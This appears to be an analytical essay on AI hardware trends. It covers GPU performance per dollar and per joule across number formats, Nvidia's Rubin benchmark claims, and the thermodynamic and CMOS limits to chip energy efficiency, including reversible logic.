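Cheaper computing has contributed less to AI progress than spending and better algorithms, and it will keep contributing only as long as chips keep improving. Dettmers thinks GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, whereas Epoch AI measures growth of 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Number formats explain much of the disagreement, because recent chips have improved far more in 8-bit and 4-bit formats than in 16-bit ones.

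### What buyers got for their money

Epoch AI's figure covers the chips that companies actually bought. For each quarter $Q$ it calculates

$$\text{performance per dollar}(Q) = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,u_i(Q)}{\sum_i p_i\,u_i(Q)},$$

where $u_i(Q)$ is the number of chips of type $i$ sold, $p_i$ is the price of each in 2025 dollars, and $T_i$ is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100, $T$ is 1,979 trillion × 8, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. Chips that take a large share of spending count for more in the average, so a brilliant chip that few people buy hardly affects it.

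The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Average performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential fit to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

Growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200. Some went to the H20, a slower chip Nvidia made for China that offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The average then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending. The 49% figure therefore depends heavily on a single change of generation, and the interval doesn't show how often such a jump will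 happen.

Performance per dollar also improved by 49% a year over a longer period, the nine years from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to the GB300. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times more cost-effective.

Counting bit-operations keeps a manufacturer from doubling its chip's score by halving the number of bits in each number. In raw operations per second, the GB300 at 4 bits is about 800 times as fast as the P100 at 16 bits, and Epoch AI's method reduces this to 200 times. For someone whose model works just as well with 4-bit numbers, the method understates the gain fourfold. But the method scores each chip at its best number format. The GB300 does 15 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits and only 5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits, so anyone using 8-bit numbers gets a third less than its score implies. For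 them, the 37-fold gain over the P100 is about 25-fold. All these speeds are theoretical peaks, and actual speeds are lower.

Epoch AI also does not price all chips on the same basis. It values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because neither sold its chips directly in this period. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 times as high as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4 times as high. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), so a GB200 priced at Nvidia's own cost would score roughly 7 times as high as an H100, above both rivals, compared with 1.8 times at its selling price. The difference in pricing has little effect on the trend, because the TPU v6e and Trainium2 made up only 5% of spending at the end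 of 2025. Nvidia's main chips alone improved 2.8-fold over the period, compared with 2.5-fold for the whole market.

Rents, however, rose in 2026. Observer reports that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's old Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and that rents for the GPU in the GB300 have risen more than 60% since its introduction. A company whose rent doubles gets half as much computing per dollar from the same chip. Epoch AI's series doesn't include these increases because it uses purchase prices and stops in 2025.

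### The same chips in the same number format

The next table shows each chip's peak speed on ordinary matrices divided by its maximum rated power, in trillions of FLOP per joule. The last column shows 16-bit speed divided by the price that Epoch AI's data imply, in billions of FLOP/s per 2025 dollar.

| Chip | Power (watts) | 16-bit per joule | 8-bit per joule | 4-bit per joule | 16-bit per dollar |
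|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 0.42 | – | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – | 38 |
| GB200 (2024) | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 67 |
| GB300 (2025) | 1,400 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 59 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 | – |

The speeds for Rubin come from Nvidia. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that the chip's power is a range because Nvidia offers two default settings. The top of each efficiency range is slightly too high, because the chip runs a little slower at 1,800 watts.

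At 16 bits, energy efficiency has been roughly flat since the GB200. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that efficiency had historically doubled every two years. If that trend had continued from the H100, a chip in 2026 would do about 5.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP per joule, more than twice Rubin's efficiency. Rahman lists a Meta chip that had reached 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule by 2024.

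Speed per chip has kept up much better. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) reports that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. Four years of that growth would take the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s to about 3,400 trillion, and Rubin reaches 4,000 trillion. But Rubin draws up to 3.3 times as much power as the H100, so most of the extra speed comes with higher electricity use.

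Energy efficiency at 8 bits is still rising quickly. Rubin does 2.7 to 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100, or 28 to 36% more each year. Both chips are compared at 8 bits, so the gain can't come from using fewer bits per number.

Epoch AI's data has no purchase price for Rubin, but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates the cost of owning one, including electricity and the data centre. It puts the hourly cost at $1.84 for each GB200 GPU, $2.36 for a GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. Rubin therefore costs 1.9 times as much per hour as the GB200 and does 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar buys about 18% less. Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, so a dollar buys 80% more. That is a little short of the doubling that 49% a year would produce over the 21 months or so between the two chips.

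These figures don't support a peak in 2018. At 16 bits, the V100 would have needed to cost about $3,300 in 2025 dollars to match the H100's price-performance, and about $2,100 to match the GB300's. Its predecessor, the P100, cost about $7,700 in 2025 dollars, and new V100s never sold for less than half that. The V100 already had tensor cores and 16-bit numbers, so neither feature can explain the gains since then. Dettmers has a better case for a later peak in 16-bit arithmetic, around the GB200 in 2024 and 2025.

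### Which gains can happen again

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a breakdown of how the company's chips got faster at inference. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (NVIDIA, 2023) covers a thousandfold gain in ten years, from the K20X to the H100. Dally's later slides, hosted by the National Academies, extend the breakdown to the Blackwell B200, for a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
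|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chips | – | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Better manufacturing, which people usually associate with Moore's law, contributed only a factor of three in 12 years. On a logarithmic scale, that is 13% of the total improvement, compared with 41% from shorter number formats and 30% from more complex instructions.

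Chips can save little more energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. In Dally's slides for the MLSys conference, a simple multiply-and-add on an older GPU took 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching and decoding the instruction took another 20 times that. A tensor-core instruction multiplies two small matrices at once, which takes 110 picojoules, and the overhead adds 22%. The total energy per joule of useful arithmetic fell from 21 joules to 1.22, a factor of 17. Removing all the remaining overhead would save only another 18%.

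Most users never got the factor of two from skipping zeros. Nvidia's method required two of every four weights to be zero, and Chu and colleagues report that programmers largely ignored it because it made models less accurate. Rubin has a new version that skips zeros as they arise, which is why Nvidia lists 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 4-bit inference but 35 × 10¹⁵ for ordinary matrices. Many engineers doubt that real models will get close to the higher number. Larger chips help every user, but they cost more to make and draw more power, so they add little to performance per dollar or per joule.

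Shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper either. Asterisk reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, and that at the 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses, it is back to its level of around 2005. Chips can still improve per dollar if each transistor does more work, or if the manufacturer charges less for it.

At 16 bits, work per transistor has stopped growing. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, Blackwell about 210 billion and Rubin 336 billion, and all three do about 12 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per billion transistors, up from about 6 trillion for the V100. Yet the GB200 offers 1.8 times the H100's 16-bit speed per dollar. By Epoch AI's prices, buyers paid about $325 per billion transistors for an H100 in 2025 and $180 for a GB200. Both chips are made on versions of the same 4-nanometre process, so this gain probably comes more from Nvidia's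 pricing than from better technology.

At 8 and 4 bits, Rubin's transistors do more than twice as much work as Blackwell's. Chu and colleagues trace its 3.5-fold gain in 4-bit speed over the GB200 to three changes:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{224}{160}}_{\text{more cores}} \times \underbrace{1.25}_{\text{faster clock}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{wider tensor cores}} = 3.5.$$

The wider tensor cores help only with 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has given more of the chip to these short number formats, assuming that developers will stop using longer ones. It can increase that share again in later chips, but by less each time, because a chip has limited room for arithmetic circuits.

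### Why shorter numbers help, and where they stop

To multiply two whole numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 of these combinations and two 4-bit numbers need 16, so halving the length cuts the multiplier to about a quarter of its size. This is why Dally counts the change from 32 bits to 8 as a factor of 16. The Next Platform counts the same change as a factor of 4, which is how much the shorter numbers reduce the data a chip has to store and move.

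Short numbers are also coarse. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Each group of 16 numbers therefore shares an 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.06, a scale of 0.01 lets the format cover the whole group. Divided by the scale, a weight of 0.034 becomes 3.4, which the chip rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.03, an error of 12%. A network can tolerate many such errors if they tend to cancel out.

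Going below 4 bits brings smaller gains. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, and the shared scale would take up a larger part of the storage. The chip also has to add up thousands of products in a longer format, and the adders for this don't shrink as much as the inputs do. 4 bits isn't a hard limit, since researchers at Microsoft have trained small language models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, but those models still use 8-bit numbers for the inputs to each layer.

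Rubin provides some evidence that 4 bits is near the useful minimum for arithmetic. As Ibarra and colleagues describe, it has a mode that stores each weight in 3 bits, which select one of eight values from a small table. Each block of 512 weights shares a table, which brings the average to 3.125 bits per weight. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this reduces the weights from about 1,490 gigabytes in another common 4-bit format to 1,094 gigabytes. But the chip converts each weight back to 8 bits before multiplying, and it does 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed. This is the trade between memory and speed that Dettmers predicted. The mode can still help when a chip serves few users at once and spends most of its time reading weights, but the gain is much smaller than that from moving from 8 bits to 4.

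Training is harder than inference at 4 bits because the changes to the weights can be tiny, and a coarse format can round them away. One remedy is to round at random. For example, 3.4 becomes 3 with 60% probability and 4 with 40%, so the average is still 3.4. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Agrusa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports using this method, with some sensitive layers kept in formats with more bits, to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's results were comparable to those of a model trained in 8-bit numbers.

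By the six-FLOP rule, that run took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the estimate for a leading 2026 model, so it doesn't prove that the method works at the largest scale. Researchers are still refining the method. *Quartet II*, a paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, offers a better way to keep rounding errors from biasing the training signal, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares competing recipes.

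Even a small drop in accuracy would offset part of the speed gain from 4-bit training. If 4-bit training left the loss 1% higher than 8-bit training did, a developer would need about 22% more compute to make up the difference, based on OpenAI's 2020 finding on compute and loss. That would reduce a twofold gain in speed to 1.6-fold.

### Is Rubin ten times better, or 39%?

Nvidia claims that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, generates up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the equivalent GB200 rack. But in September 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that Rubin would earn only 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup, according to Asianet Newsable.

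Part of the gap comes from the older baseline. In July, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents Nvidia's chips to customers, published the first measurement of the tenfold gain, comparing a pre-production Rubin rack with GB200 results from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues point out that software has since made the GB200 considerably faster. The GB300 is also a better chip than the GB200.

The speed at which each user receives tokens matters even more. An operator can batch many users together, which produces many tokens but slows each reply, or serve fewer users faster. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with the GB300's performance. Rubin generated about twice as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as many at 200. At 300, the ratio rose to 5.4, mainly because the GB300 could barely run that fast.

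More recent results show the same effect in an extreme form. In November, NVIDIA (2026) published provisional scores for Kimi K3 on MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark for AI agents, with a minimum speed of 50 tokens per second for each user. A system of 32 Rubin GPUs generated 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts, or 2.4 joules per token. A system of 48 GB300 GPUs generated 2,210 tokens per second on 60 kilowatts, or 27 joules per token. Rubin was 11 times as efficient, but it was handling 1,024 requests, while the GB300 system was handling only 48, one for each GPU. To meet the benchmark, the older chip had to run very inefficiently, in a way that an operator with a choice would avoid.

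Revenue depends on the best choice for each chip. This example uses invented figures to show how a tenfold gain and a 40% gain can both be true. Each entry is the output of one megawatt in an hour.

| | Slow service, $1 per million tokens | Fast service, $4 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 1,000 million tokens, $1,000 | 35 million tokens, $140 |
| Rubin | 1,300 million tokens, $1,300 | 350 million tokens, $1,400 |

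Rubin produces ten times as many fast tokens as the GB300. But an operator with GB300s would sell slow tokens instead and earn $1,000, so replacing the GB300s with Rubin raises revenue by 40%. If customers would pay $10 for fast tokens, Rubin would earn $3,500, or 3.5 times as much as the GB300s. The 39% therefore depends on what customers will pay for speed, which could change quickly as people use more agents.

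The same reasoning applies to even larger claims. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* compares Rubin with the GB300 on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays realistic coding sessions and that also produced the 39% figure. SemiAnalysis's own AgentX results include a 67-fold advantage in throughput for a given cost of ownership at 170 tokens per second.

The twofold gain at low speeds is a better guide than the tenfold one to how much AI the world can run on a fixed supply of electricity. It is also close to the 1.4- to 1.8-fold improvement in Rubin's peak 4-bit performance per joule. The gain will be much larger for someone who needs an agent to finish a long task quickly.

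### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

Nvidia began shipping Rubin in quantity in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so older chips still make up most sales. The Taiwanese news site udn reported in November that a shortage of the newest high-bandwidth memory had pushed large-scale deliveries from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027. Nvidia has also lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from the 22 terabytes per second it announced in January to 19.2, after Chu and colleagues warned that memory makers were struggling to reach the target.

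The next version, Rubin Ultra, was due in 2027 in a new rack called Kyber, which joins 144 GPUs. In July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covered SemiAnalysis's finding that problems with a large circuit board in the rack had delayed it by a year. Nvidia had also dropped a temporary alternative after customers objected. Nvidia denied the delay, and suppliers said it was unlikely to change the plans for the chips (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). A week later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the roadmap was intact, but he didn't address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Huang left the company in November, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, repeated that the roadmap was "on track" (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion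 as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra in 2027 in its present racks, which would each hold half as many GPUs.

Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is due in 2028. According to udn, Nvidia plans to make it on A16, a more advanced process from the chipmaker TSMC that delivers power through the back of the chip. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to stack silicon in layers. They also call it a completely new architecture, so programmers will have to rewrite many of the kernels they wrote for Blackwell and Rubin. Its early results may therefore understate what it can do.

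Feynman will be a good test of whether hardware gains are running out, because Nvidia has little room left to move to shorter number formats. If efficiency keeps growing from Rubin's level at Rahman's historical trend of 40% a year, it would reach about 30 to 38 trillion 4-bit FLOP per joule in 2028. If Feynman reaches that range on ordinary matrices, without skipping zeros, chips can keep improving at the old rate without shorter formats. A result closer to 20 trillion would mean that 4-bit efficiency is levelling off, as 16-bit efficiency already has.

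## How close digital chips are to physical limits on energy

If the energy efficiency of chips levels off, the cause could be physics or a shortage of good engineering ideas. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and Nvidia's Rubin uses about 20 million times that much for one 4-bit operation. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) likewise puts digital accelerators about 10⁷ times above their limit. Ordinary digital chips can't close most of this gap, because a reliable transistor needs far more than the minimum energy and each operation takes many transistors and wires. Given these requirements, their efficiency can probably improve by a factor of a few hundred.

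### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the minimum in 1961. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has one afterwards, so its entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature $T$, that means releasing heat of at least

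$$kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}$$

at 300 K, or about 27 °C. One joule could therefore erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cautions against comparing this number directly with FLOP per joule, because one FLOP changes many bits inside the chip.

Ordinary logic routinely erases information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from the output alone.

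Cooling the chip doesn't help. At 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium, the limit is 71 times lower than at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 K to a room at 300 K, which cancels the gain. Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that a superconducting memory bit could work at about five times the 4.2 K limit (TechRadar, *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*). Their figure leaves out refrigeration and relies partly on simulation, and one of their paper's reviewers said they had not measured the work at all.

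### Why reliable switching needs more

Heat makes electrons move at random, and occasionally a random push is strong enough to flip a bit. If flipping the bit takes energy $E$, each push has a probability of roughly $e^{-E/kT}$ of doing so. At the Landauer limit this probability is one half, so the bit would be useless.

If a tenth of Rubin's 336 billion transistors switched in each cycle, at two billion cycles a second, the chip would make about 7 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. With an energy barrier of 30 $kT$, about six million of those would go wrong every second. Reducing this to about one error a year would take a barrier of 63 $kT$, which is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or 90 times the Landauer limit. This calculation is crude because it assumes one chance of error per switch. But the error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so even a thousandfold mistake in the error rate would change the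 required barrier by only 7 $kT$.

Mamaluy and colleagues use about 100 $kT$, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ J), as the floor for switching energy. In their simulations, switching one of today's most advanced transistors takes 30 to 50 attojoules, roughly a hundred times the floor. They note that neural networks tolerate some errors, so AI chips might be able to operate below the floor.

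### The limit for digital CMOS

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the best that digital CMOS could ever do. They assume that the chip works with 4-bit numbers at about room temperature, and that whenever it charges a transistor or wire, the energy ends up as heat. The energy per operation is then

$$E = \underbrace{Q_S N_T}_{\text{switching}} + \underbrace{C_L\, L\, N\, V^2}_{\text{wires}},$$

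where $Q_S$ is the energy per transistor switch and $N_T$ the number of switches per operation. In the second term, $C_L$ is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes per volt), $L$ the average length of a wire, $N$ the number of wires charged per operation and $V$ the supply voltage.

The estimate uses a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J for $Q_S$, which covers the published estimates of the energy needed for reliable switching. The range for $N_T$ is based on a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. This circuit has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, for a total of 368 transistors, rounded down to 300 because a designer could probably use slightly fewer. Usually only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a cycle, so the minimum is 30. The maximum of 3,000 allows for ten times as many transistors, to control the arithmetic, and assumes that all of them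 switch. This overhead seems realistic because the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times what a bare multiplier would need.

Multiplying the extremes gives 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ J per operation. If switching were the only use of energy, chips could therefore perform between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule.

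Wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance has stayed near 200 picofarads per metre since at least 2007, because thinner wires have more resistance and better insulating materials tend to be too brittle to manufacture. Ho and his co-authors still allow for a tenfold reduction. From the H100's power use, they estimate that the present wire length is about 240 nanometres per transistor, five times the spacing between transistor gates. If that ratio holds as transistors shrink, the length could fall to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres. They assume at least one wire per switch, so $N$ has the same range as $N_T$.

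Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its current would be only four times higher when on than when off, and complex logic would hardly work. Circuits also run slowly at low voltages, so current has longer to leak during each operation. Studies of real circuits find the lowest total energy at around 0.2 volts. The paper uses 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

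With these inputs, wires alone would allow 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. The paper prints a narrower range, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, which the formula gives if the voltage isn't squared. Its combined estimate seems to square the voltage correctly, because otherwise the same inputs would give an average of at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁵.

Leakage is small. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older ones, they would lose 520 watts, close to the chip's whole power budget. FinFETs, whose gate controls a raised channel from three sides, leak so little that the total could be about a hundredth of a watt. Ho's team therefore leaves leakage out, assuming voltages don't fall too far.

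Drawing thousands of random combinations from these ranges gives an average limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. The next table shows how much the limit changes when one input moves from its worst value to its best while the others stay at the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges.

| Input | Range | Change in the limit |
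|---|---|---|
| Switches and wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 100× |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 6× |
| Energy per switch | 0.03 to 1 attojoule | 5× |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 4× |
| Wire capacitance | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre | 3× |

The number of switches matters most by far, and it depends more on circuit design than on physics. The lowest estimate of this number is probably too low, because the paper's multiplier leaves out the long adders that an AI chip needs to sum the products.

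### Reading a bit costs more than using it

The estimate also leaves out memory. Its wire lengths are those inside the arithmetic circuits, although a real chip has to fetch its numbers from much further away. Ho and colleagues list typical energy costs in present hardware:

| Event | Energy (femtojoules) | Compared with one 16-bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1–100 | under 1× |
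| One 16-bit operation | 150 | 1× |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 | 4× |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 | 7–70× |
| Reading one bit from memory | 5,000 | 33× |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes 80,000 femtojoules, about as much energy as 530 operations on it, so chips depend on reusing each number they read, which matrix multiplication allows.

More efficient arithmetic circuits would require the chip to reuse each number it reads from memory even more. At the CMOS limit, an operation would take 0.21 femtojoules, while reading a 4-bit number from today's memory would still take 20,000 femtojoules. The chip would have to use each number about 94,000 times for memory to take no more energy than arithmetic. Multiplying matrices about 94,000 on a side would allow that much reuse if the chip read every number only once, but the matrices in language models are closer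 to 10,000 on a side. Without much more efficient memory, even a chip whose arithmetic circuits reached the CMOS limit would fall far short of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule on real workloads.

### How much room a 2026 chip has left

The paper's limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule is for 4-bit numbers, but chips in 2023 mostly did AI arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number's length, so the paper divides the limit by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

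Rubin needs no conversion at 4 bits. The table uses Rubin's peak speed on ordinary matrices and its range of power settings, and gives efficiency in trillions of FLOP per joule.

| Number format | CMOS limit | Rubin | Room left | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4,700 | 15–19 | 240–310× | 16–17 |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 7.6–9.7 | 120–155× | 14–15 |
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.7–2.2 | 130–170× | about 15 |

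For the whole of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site, including cooling and networking, the room at 4 bits is about 340-fold.

Rubin has more room to improve at 4 bits than the H100 had at 16 because of the paper's rule for converting between formats. Under that rule, going from 8 bits to 4 raises the limit fourfold, but Rubin does only twice as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. Either Nvidia could make its 4-bit circuits much more efficient, or the 4-bit limit is too optimistic because some parts of the chip, such as the long adders, don't shrink with the multiplier. The 8-bit row is probably more reliable.

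The 40% growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a fivefold error in the limit moves the date by only about five years, so digital arithmetic would reach the limit between the late 2030s and the late 2040s. The rate itself is less certain. Efficiency at 8 bits has grown 28 to 36% a year since the H100, and at that pace reaching the limit would take 16 to 20 years instead of 14 to 15. At 16 bits it has grown only 5 to 12% a year, which would put the limit more than 40 years away, but only because users would be getting efficiency gains more slowly.

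The CMOS limit would also cap how much computing a dollar can buy even if chips were free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would pay for 1.7 × 10²³ operations at the limit. A training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the estimate for a leading model of 2026, would then use under $8,000 of electricity, compared with about $2.6 million at the Rubin site's 4-bit peak. Both figures are small compared with the price of the chips. When Ho's paper came out, an H100 sold for about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years.

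### Chips could stall well before the limit

Nobody has a plan for reaching 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. At peak speed, Rubin uses 52 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation. That is enough energy to switch a transistor that takes 30 to 50 attojoules between 1,000 and 2,200 times, which is within the paper's range for switches per operation, even though Rubin's figure includes wires and memory. Most of the remaining gain would therefore have to come from reducing the energy per switch. The middle of the paper's range for that energy is 0.17 attojoules, about 1/200 of today's figure and less than half the reliability floor that Mamaluy and colleagues use.

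Lower voltage would supply part of this. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, the gate of an advanced transistor has a capacitance of about 64 attofarads. At 0.2 volts it would take

$$CV^2 = 64 \times 10^{-18} \times 0.2^2 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-18}\ \text{J},$$

or 2.6 attojoules. To get down to 0.4, manufacturers would also have to reduce the capacitance more than sixfold.

The chip industry forecasts much less improvement. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which Ho's paper draws on, projects that by 2037 the spacing between gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres, chips will run at 0.6 volts, and the capacitance of wires will not improve. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the wires would use 4.1 femtojoules per operation. Switching 300 of today's transistors at 0.6 volts would add 6.9 femtojoules, for a total of 11, or about 9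 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is about five times Rubin's efficiency, a gain that would take less than five years at 40% a year.

This is somewhat pessimistic, because gate capacitance should fall and designers might need fewer than 300 switches. But even if switching took no energy, the wires would limit the gain to 13 to 16 times. Thermodynamics leaves a lot of room for improvement, so it gives little support to Dettmers's claim that digital computers are close to a hard limit. The roadmap supports that claim much more strongly. The US Department of Energy's target of a thousandfold gain in twenty years is about three times the gain the central estimate allows for 4-bit arithmetic, so meeting it would probably require circuits that break one of the paper's assumptions.

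### How reversible logic recovers energy

One such assumption is that a chip turns all the energy it uses into heat. Reversible, or adiabatic, circuits return some of that energy to the power supply.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains the difference. When an ordinary gate switches on, it suddenly connects an uncharged wire to a supply at voltage $V$. The wire stores $\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2$, and an equal amount turns into heat in the transistor, however fast the wire charges. When the gate switches off, the stored energy turns into heat too.

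In an adiabatic circuit, the supply voltage rises gradually over a time $T$. The current is then a steady $CV/T$. Heat is current squared times resistance times time, so the loss is

$$\left(\frac{CV}{T}\right)^2 R\,T = \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2.$$

When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply. The product $RC$ is the wire's natural charging time. A ramp lasting 20 times as long loses a tenth of the usual $\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2$, and one lasting 200 times as long loses a hundredth, so making the ramp ten times slower cuts the remaining loss by 90%.

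For this to work, the circuit needs a path that leads the charge back, and the right path depends on whether the bit is a 0 or a 1. Once the circuit has erased the information that determined the bit, it can't select the right path and has to dump the charge. Erasing a bit therefore dissipates the full switching energy, which Thornton puts at about a million times the Landauer limit. So reversible logic could be useful long before ordinary chips get near that limit.

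Landauer thought a computer that never erased anything would soon fill its memory with old results. His colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this in 1973, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This doubles the running time, though Bennett showed in 1989 that using a little extra memory can save much of that time.

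### Why reversible chips are slow and large

Reversible logic needs extra hardware. In the design that Frank, Brocato and colleagues present in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020), each signal needs four wires instead of one, and each clock cycle has eight steps, each long enough for the voltage to ramp gradually. The chip needs eight supply voltages that rise and fall at different times. No transistor may switch on while there is a voltage across it, or off while it carries current, since either would waste energy. The circuit that generates the ramps must also be very efficient, or it will waste the energy the logic saves. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) also predicts that chips will get larger when engineers convert them from ordinary CMOS.

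Running ever more slowly doesn't save energy indefinitely, because transistors leak the whole time. If the ramp loses $A/T$ and leakage loses $PT$, the total is lowest when the two are equal:

$$T = \sqrt{A/P}, \qquad E_{\min} = 2\sqrt{AP}.$$

To cut the minimum energy tenfold by reducing leakage, engineers would have to reduce leakage a hundredfold and run the chip ten times slower. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) gives the same relationship for adiabatic circuits in general.

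AI is better suited to slow chips than most software is, because thousands of chips can share the work. Ten chips, each running at a tenth of the speed of one fast chip, would together do as much work and, in the ideal case, use a tenth of the energy. According to Quanta Magazine, cooler chips could also sit closer together, which would shorten the distance data has to travel.

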